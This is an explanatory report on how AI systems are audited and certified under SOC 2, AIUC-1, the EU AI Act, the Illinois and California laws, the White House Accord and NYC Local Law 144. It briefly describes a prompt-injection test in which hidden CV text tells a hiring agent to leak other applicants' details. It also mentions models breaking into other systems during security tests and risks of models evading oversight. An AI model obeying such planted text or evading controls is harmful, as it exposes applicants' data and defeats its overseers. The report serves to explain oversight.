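American companies that buy software are more used to asking for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's membership body, wrote the criteria, and its members earn the fees because only licensed accountants can sign the reports. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the criteria as a framework for assessing controls over organisations' information systems.

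The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a type 2 report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The result is an opinion with a description of the tests, not a certification, so the phrase "SOC 2 certified", which vendors' websites often use, is not strictly accurate.

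For the CV-scoring tool, a type 2 report could show the employer that the vendor removed former employees' access promptly and that a second person approved each change to the software. This is useful to know about a company that holds thousands of CVs, but it doesn't show whether the scores are any good. The nearest category is processing integrity, which concerns complete, valid and accurate processing. However, the accountant judges accuracy against the vendor's own objectives, so a system that correctly calculates a useless score could pass.

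The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria. It opened a consultation in October 2026, and comments are due by January 15, 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026).

Accountants don't need SOC 2 to examine AI, because their general attestation standards let them report on almost any subject. The main condition is that the criteria be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to the report's readers. NIST's requirement that a system be "valid and reliable" would probably not qualify on its own, since competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts under it. A precise claim from the vendor could qualify, such as that the tool rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants for customer-service jobs, measured by a stated method on a stated sample.

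The accountant could then offer one of three services. An examination ends in an opinion with a high level of assurance. A review involves less work and gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without an opinion, such as "34 of the 400 qualified applicants in the sample were rejected". This last service might suit AI best for now because it doesn't require a settled pass mark, which AI doesn't yet have, but it leaves the reader to decide what the findings mean.

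Firms already sell some of this work, including impact and risk assessments and tests of whether models meet specific performance criteria, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, a specialist named Kostelec expects most examinations of how a system functions to take place at developers, while examinations at companies using AI may focus more on governance. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an accountant quoted in the same article, prefers the term "assurance over AI" to "AI audit." In American accounting, "audit" normally means an examination of financial statements, so a client could assume that an AI audit rests on equally settled rules.

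### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone further towards testing performance. The start-up sells certification and insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing records. It wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

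According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit, typically those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. AIUC staff then look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help close those gaps. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report.

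If the CV vendor turns its tool into an agent that also emails applicants and books interviews, a tester might submit a CV with hidden text telling the agent to send back other applicants' details. If the agent does so, the tester has found a fault that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an ordinary SOC 2 report probably wouldn't reveal. AIUC repeats the tests and updates the standard every quarter. That is much more often than a yearly surveillance visit, but a vendor that changes its agent every two weeks would still release about six versions between rounds of tests.

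In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The accountant reports on the company's controls, and the AIUC tests show how its agents behave under attack. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, welcomes the combination in *Schellman CEO* but adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results if assessors lack expertise or independence.

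AIUC writes the standard, helps clients prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates, accredits the audit firms and sells insurance. On the ISO route, separate organisations write the standard, certify the company and accredit the certifier, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from consulting on management systems. AIUC earns more if more companies pass. Selling insurance could encourage it to test more strictly, since an insurer loses money when a badly tested agent causes damage, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear.

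Other firms also have several interests in the standard. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews its staff to record their expertise, and announced at the same time that it would join the consortium that helps shape the standard. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certification was evidence of rigour but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

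### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

All the certificates and reports above are voluntary unless a customer insists on one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes conformity assessment compulsory for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also requires a quality management system, so it covers both the product and the provider's procedures. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold.

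For most high-risk uses, no outside assessor checks all this. The Act's Annex III lists eight fields, and in seven of them the provider assesses itself: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The vendor of the CV-scoring tool would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the legal requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. In auditing terms, this is a first-party assessment. A national authority does not have to approve the product first, but it can inspect it later and order changes.

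Providers in these fields can also argue that a system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk rules. They must document this assessment, show it to authorities on request, and register the system. The CV vendor could not use this exception, because a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk under the Act.

The eighth field is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or infer their emotions. Here the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

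Products such as medical devices follow a different route. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under EU product law, the provider follows that law's procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. A notified body examining software that reads X-rays would therefore check the medical device and AI Act requirements together.

A notified body can examine the data sets as well as the provider's procedures, and it can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If all other reasonable means fail, it can ask for access to the model's internal parameters. Of all the routes to a certificate, assessment by a notified body gives an outsider the strongest legal basis for testing a product's performance, but most high-risk systems will never go through it.

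The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the product rules. Assessors already designated under product laws, such as the one for medical devices, can now also examine AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The regulation also clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements for the product.

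### Harmonised standards and the delay

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission to one of the recognised European standards organisations. The organisation writes the standard, and the Commission reviews it and, if the review is favourable, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained this procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, adding that manufacturers who rely on a standard cited there are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law.

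A vendor that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity" with the EU AI Act, but only for the requirements the standard covers. If the standard covers data quality, for example, an authority must presume that the vendor's data meets the Act's requirements, though it can still show that the system falls short or that the standard itself is deficient. The standards are voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't follow them must persuade the authority that it meets each requirement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

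The first standard to reach that status is EN 18286, on quality management systems, which many guides still call by its draft number, prEN 18286. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, adopted it on July 12, 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication and described it as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The presumption of conformity depends on the Commission's citation of the standard, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates to October 14.

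EN 18286 is also a standard about procedures. It covers how the vendor should organise development, documentation and control over a product's life, but contains little on how well a CV scorer must work. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects are meant to complete the set. Until they do, the exemptions from outside assessment are narrower in practice than they appear. A company selling face recognition could not yet avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, because EN 18286 covers quality management and not the requirements for the product.

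Private organisations are therefore writing texts with considerable legal force, and outsiders have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 27, 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has raised this problem with the Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC, a European consumer group, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But companies have more staff to send to technical committees, and they benefit directly if a standard matches what they already do.

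Late standards also delayed the law. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. In the Omnibus, the European Union attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to the late standards and partly to member states being slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

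The delay lets the CV vendor sell the tool in Europe for sixteen more months without any conformity assessment under the AI Act. An employer that wants evidence before then has to ask for it in the contract. The available options differ in what they examine and how soon the result goes out of date.

| Route | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Against what | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
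| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's AI management system | Certification body, ideally an accredited one | ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own policies | Three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year |
| SOC 2 type 2 report | Controls over information systems | Licensed accountant | AICPA criteria for security and any other categories chosen | No formal expiry; it covers a past period, and customers usually want a new one each year |
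| Attestation of a specific AI claim | The claim, such as a maximum miss rate | Licensed accountant | Criteria stated in the report | Only the date or period examined |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent's behaviour and the safeguards around it | AIUC, with an audit firm collecting evidence | AIUC-1 | Depends on tests repeated every quarter |
| EU self-assessment | The product and the quality management system | The provider itself | AI Act requirements, with harmonised standards as an aid | Until the provider substantially modifies the system |
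| EU notified-body certificate | The product and the quality management system | Notified body, or a public authority in some cases | AI Act requirements, plus product law where it applies | Up to four years for biometric systems and five for regulated products, unless a substantial modification comes first |

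## Who must now be audited under American law, and by whom?

Few American laws require outside audits of AI. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require any company to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make such audits mandatory.

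### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026 by votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on July 6. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies.

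The Act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days if the training run used 40% of its capacity. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model before release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only "large frontier developers", those with gross revenue of more than $500 million a year, must hire an auditor.

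The vendor of the CV-scoring tool is outside the Act even if it builds its tool on a frontier model, because another company trained that model. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but earns $100 million a year would not need an auditor either, however capable its models. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of an audit, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The fixed computing threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

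The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan. The audits start a year later, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it defines, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to incidents. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models as well as public releases, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or makes significant internal use of it.

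According to Cooley, the auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls and governance. In the report, the auditor must identify material deviations from the Act's requirements and recommend improvements where appropriate.

Suppose a developer's framework includes a test, scored from 0 to 100, of how much a model helps with cyberattacks. The developer promises to add safeguards before anyone uses a model that scores above 60. The auditor finds from the records that the company gave its engineers a model with a score of 72 three weeks before the safeguards were ready. The auditor can report this deviation with some confidence. But the Act sets no threshold for this test, so a competitor could set its threshold at 80, release a similar model without extra safeguards, and receive a clean report. Developers must describe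 how they incorporate national and international standards, which the auditor can compare with the threshold, but the standards available in 2026 contain few such numbers.

The auditor also checks whether the company met its reporting duties. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that noticed an incident about a week after it happened, as OpenAI did with its models' attack on Hugging Face, could still report on time. A useful audit would therefore also check whether the company's monitoring detects incidents promptly.

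### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report. It must also give the report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. This improves on the voluntary reviews of 2026, some of which the company could veto, because the developer cannot withhold the report entirely and two public authorities will be able to question what it left out. Journalists may find it harder to get that information, because the Act also exempts specified information from the state's freedom of information law.

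The Act provides for civil penalties, which are fines a court can impose without a criminal conviction. It does not create a private right of action, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act itself. Enforcement depends on public officials, who will need the expertise to read a technical report and the determination to pursue some of the richest companies in the world.

Developers still have reason to take the reports seriously. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators, since it may expose unresolved risks or gaps between a company's written policies and its practices. The findings could also become evidence in lawsuits brought under other laws. Cooley advises companies to prepare early and to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential. This is normal legal advice, but if a company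 runs its preparations through its lawyers, an auditor may be unable to see some of its frankest internal discussions.

### Which auditing standards are "generally accepted"?

Illinois requires auditors to have suitable expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though no standards for auditing AI are generally accepted yet.

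In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are a particular set of rules, which the AICPA maintains for audits of private companies' accounts. They govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. The auditor judges whether the accounts are correct using a separate set of rules, generally accepted accounting principles.

Parts of the first rulebook would transfer to AI fairly well. Like an accountant, an auditor of a frontier developer should plan the work, keep records, supervise junior staff and have enough evidence for each conclusion. It is harder to decide how much evidence is enough. For example, a developer's framework might promise safeguards that stop 99% of attempts to get help with making a weapon. One auditor might pick 25 entries from the developer's test logs and confirm that staff recorded them correctly. Another might make 300 fresh attempts,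 all of which fail. She could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed, while the first auditor would have learned only that the company keeps accurate records. Both could argue that they followed accepted practice.

AI has no equivalent of the second rulebook. The closest thing in Illinois is the developer's own framework and the list of subjects it must cover.

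A court could read the phrase literally, as the accountants' rulebook. That would favour accounting firms, although the rulebook was written for financial statements and fits AI badly. Officials will more likely accept whatever careful AI auditors commonly do, which gives the first few auditors a lot of freedom to set the standard. Illinois could narrow the choice before 2028, because the Act directs the emergency management agency to issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general. The most helpful guidance for auditors would specify when they must run their own tests and when they may rely on the developer's.

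### What California requires of auditors

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Cooley points out that neither law requires an independent audit. On September 9, 2026, California added two laws that deal with the auditors instead.

California's SB 813 creates an official designation for auditors with proven expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), what criteria it must meet, and how it can lose the title. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, can assess the risks of AI systems, and manage their conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot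 depend on the result. Grounds for suspension will include misleading reports, poor documentation and weak cybersecurity.

The law leaves each applicant to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods for testing AI systems, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent to use them. Two IVOs could therefore examine the CV-scoring tool with different metrics and reach opposite verdicts, as the three auditors did under NIST's framework. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which should at least make such differences visible. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

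The agency must also hold working groups on standards and procedures that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they work for companies that may later hire the IVOs. Including competitors may limit any single company's influence, though competitors can also share an interest in easy criteria.

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build, sell or use AI in California. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

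Before passing SB 813, the legislature removed a proposed state commission and two sets of standards for AI systems, the "minimum compliance standard" and the "advanced safety standard". Readers may still see these in descriptions of the bill, such as a July 2026 analysis for the California Assembly. The legislature had already dropped a provision in the 2025 version that would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

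### California's registry of AI auditors

The companion law is stricter. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must pay an annual fee, give the agency specified information, and display a registration number in their advertising. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law.

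Every auditor who does covered work must register, but designation as an IVO is optional and is meant to show special expertise. SB 813 does not reserve any work for IVOs, so the title's value will depend on how customers, courts and other governments treat it.

SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the CV vendor hires someone to check the controls that keep its tool within California's discrimination law, the audit is covered. If an employer pays a statistician to measure how many qualified applicants the tool rejects, purely to decide whether to buy it, the work probably isn't covered. An audit of a San Francisco developer's compliance with Illinois law is harder to classify, because "state law" in a California statute normally means California's. But the developer's framework will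 usually serve both states' laws, so a cautious auditor would register.

AB 1405 bars an auditor from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. An auditor also may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the attorney general.

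An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted rule lets an auditor apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes to work there a reason to be lenient. The general ban on compromising relationships might cover an understanding between the two about a future job, but such an understanding would be difficult to prove.

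Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, since they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the board, which must investigate and report back. As a result, two auditors doing the same work may answer to different regulators.

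### Are there enough auditors?

California's legislators partly accepted the trade associations' objection that AI auditing is not ready. The first versions of AB 1405 would have started registration on January 1, 2027, but the enacted law starts it two years later. Virginia has been even more cautious, and its HB 797 provides for a study but requires no one to be audited.

The objection is strongest when it concerns methods. Extra time does not produce an agreed way to test a safeguard unless someone develops one, and in California that is now the job of the agency and its working groups. The first Illinois audits can begin on the day by which California must publish its criteria for IVOs, a year before the registry has to open. Illinois developers will therefore choose their first auditors without help from the criteria or the registry.

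Only a handful of companies both train models on this scale and earn more than $500 million a year, so Illinois needs just a few competent audit teams, and the shortage of auditors is less serious than it might seem. Waiting for more auditors could also prolong the shortage, since firms are unlikely to train many until they have customers, and a legal requirement is the surest way to provide some. The shortage would be a bigger problem if the requirement covered every company using AI, because thousands of audits would fall due before anyone knew how to do them well.

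### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The agreement itself is one page long and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them:

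- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
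- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The language about breaking into other systems responds to the security-test incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

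The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies later agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The December list names SpaceX, which owns xAI, in place of xAI.

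### What the accord leaves open

Under these deadlines, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will apply. This can work because the auditor could spend January reading documents and interviewing staff. An auditor who arrives early might even improve the standards, but an auditor who helps write them is then in a poor position to criticise them.

The company will also write those standards itself. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, but set no deadline. Until they finish, auditors at Google and Meta may check quite different controls, so good results at both would not show that the two companies are equally careful.

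The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves the scope of the work unclear. An evaluator could meet the commitment by running a set of tests on a model, without looking at who approved its release or whether anyone acted on earlier warnings. Those tests would be useful, but they would not be an audit of the company's controls. Much will depend on the contracts the companies sign in December.

Stan notes that the auditors' work itself has no deadline, so a company can keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and receiving the first report a year or two later. The report then goes to a committee of the company's own board. Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines call for publishing the report or giving it to the government. The committee is supposed to be independent, but at Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the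 directors.

Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, argued in November that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm already holds accreditations that many rivals lack. Her question is still fair, since the California registry will open up to two years after these auditors start work and will cover them only if their work concerns compliance with state law.

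Despite these gaps, the accord may bring auditors into the companies a year before Illinois does. It could produce the first real examples of how to audit a frontier developer if the companies choose demanding auditors and let them publish. But outsiders may be unable to tell if the companies choose lenient auditors instead.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act for comment by June 2026. In July, Obernolte sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither had become law by early December.

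The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside examination. The wider requirement, which resembles the Illinois one, is that each "large frontier developer" hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer complies with its own published framework. The auditor would need demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The bill refers to generally accepted auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which avoids the accountants' term of art but does not specify which methods are generally accepted.

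Its definition of a large developer relies mainly on spending. A frontier developer would qualify if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and $4 billion of development costs would need an audit under this bill but not in Illinois. A laboratory with no product or revenue would be exempt under both the bill and Illinois law. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

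The bill would also require the largest companies to have an IVO assess whether their safety measures are good enough. This applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Unlike California's IVOs, they would have a federal licence and a compulsory role.

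Illinois has no equivalent of this adequacy assessment. In the earlier example, an auditor could report that a developer broke its own rule about a score of 60, but would have no basis for objecting to a rival's choice of 80. A federal IVO would have to consider whether each threshold was safe enough.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company's safety measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

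The definition is clear in principle but extremely hard to apply. If a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, an assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 3% would calculate $30 billion and fail it. Nobody in 2026 can measure such probabilities well enough to say which assessor is right. The example also assumes a dollar value for deaths, which the bill does not provide.

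An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet this test. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. This would give assessors a strong reason to look hard for problems. It might also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending every safeguard they can think of, and developers may then struggle to identify the few that matter.

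### Federal law and the states

Congress could also preempt the state laws, replacing them with federal rules on the same subject. In 2025, Obernolte supported a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would give states some role in the federal system by letting their attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals.

Developers understandably object to separate state laws. If ten states each required a slightly different audit, a company would pay heavily to prove the same things ten times. Illinois and California have both tried to limit this duplication. The Illinois Act provides for interoperability with certain other regulatory regimes, and under California's SB 813, the agency must, where practicable, accept reports prepared for similar requirements.

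The timing of preemption matters as much as the principle, because state law could disappear before anything replaces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, warns that federal plans rely on things that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. It expects these to take several years to build, whereas preemption can take effect at once.

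The FRONTIER Act would give companies one year from enactment to hire their first compliance auditor, which would leave a gap if Congress preempted state audit duties immediately. If Congress enacted the Act with immediate preemption on July 1, 2027, Illinois would lose its audit requirement six months before the first audits were due to begin. Companies would then have until July 1, 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal law, and the reports would come later still. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state audit duties in force until the federal ones start.

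As of early December 2026, companies and auditors face the following dates.

| Date | Who is affected | What happens | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | They sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| December 31, 2026 | The same companies, with SpaceX listed for xAI | Deadline to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for safety controls | Voluntary |
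| January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers covered by the Illinois Act | The Act takes effect, without the audit requirement | Binding |
| January 31, 2027 | The accord's signatories | Deadline for minimum internal standards; the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting | Voluntary |
| January 1, 2028 | Large frontier developers covered by the Illinois Act | Annual independent audits begin, or 90 days after a company first qualifies | Binding, with civil penalties |
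| January 1, 2028 | California's Government Operations Agency | Deadline to publish the terms for becoming an IVO | Binding on the agency; companies need not hire an IVO |
| January 1, 2029 | Anyone offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California | The registry must be open, and unregistered auditors may no longer do this work | Binding on auditors |
| One year after enactment, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers nationwide | Deadline to hire an auditor for the first annual compliance audit | None unless enacted |

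## Did earlier laws that required algorithm audits work?

Two older laws require outside audits of algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 has covered hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The New York law has produced few public audits, and they don't show whether hiring has become fairer. Companies have much less discretion to decide that the European law doesn't apply to them, but its auditors have to judge compliance with vaguer duties.

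### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules and enforces them. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

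The law requires a test but doesn't set a result the tool must achieve. An employer whose tool does badly on the test can publish the figures and keep using it, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The law also places no duty on the vendor, which often holds the data the auditor needs.

### The impact ratio

The audit's central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. Suppose the CV-scoring tool invites 240 of 600 men (40%) and 170 of 500 women (34%) to interview. The women's impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.40, or 0.85, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. The combinations can reveal disparities within a group. In one of the city's worked examples, the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but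 0.33 for Asian women.

The ratio does not show whether the tool finds good candidates. If 200 of the 500 women are qualified, all 170 women it invites might be qualified, or only 20 of them might be, and the ratio is 0.85 either way. Inviting candidates at random would produce a ratio close to 1.

Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the bell-curve example from the first section, with equal numbers of men and women, about 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the candidates above a cut-off that 10% of men reach, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.69. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that the median measure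 cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and has to use the measure itself.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do among 2,571 applicants. This avoids a misleading number, but the audit may then report no ratio for the smallest groups.

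Missing data can matter even more. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall to 170 of 600, and their ratio to 0.71. If it invited every one, the ratio would rise to 1.13. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the 116 audits that could be found from the law's first sixteen months. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the audits gave the number of such applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The paper acknowledges that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Assuming instead that they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants lowers the figure to 28%.

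### The search for posted audits

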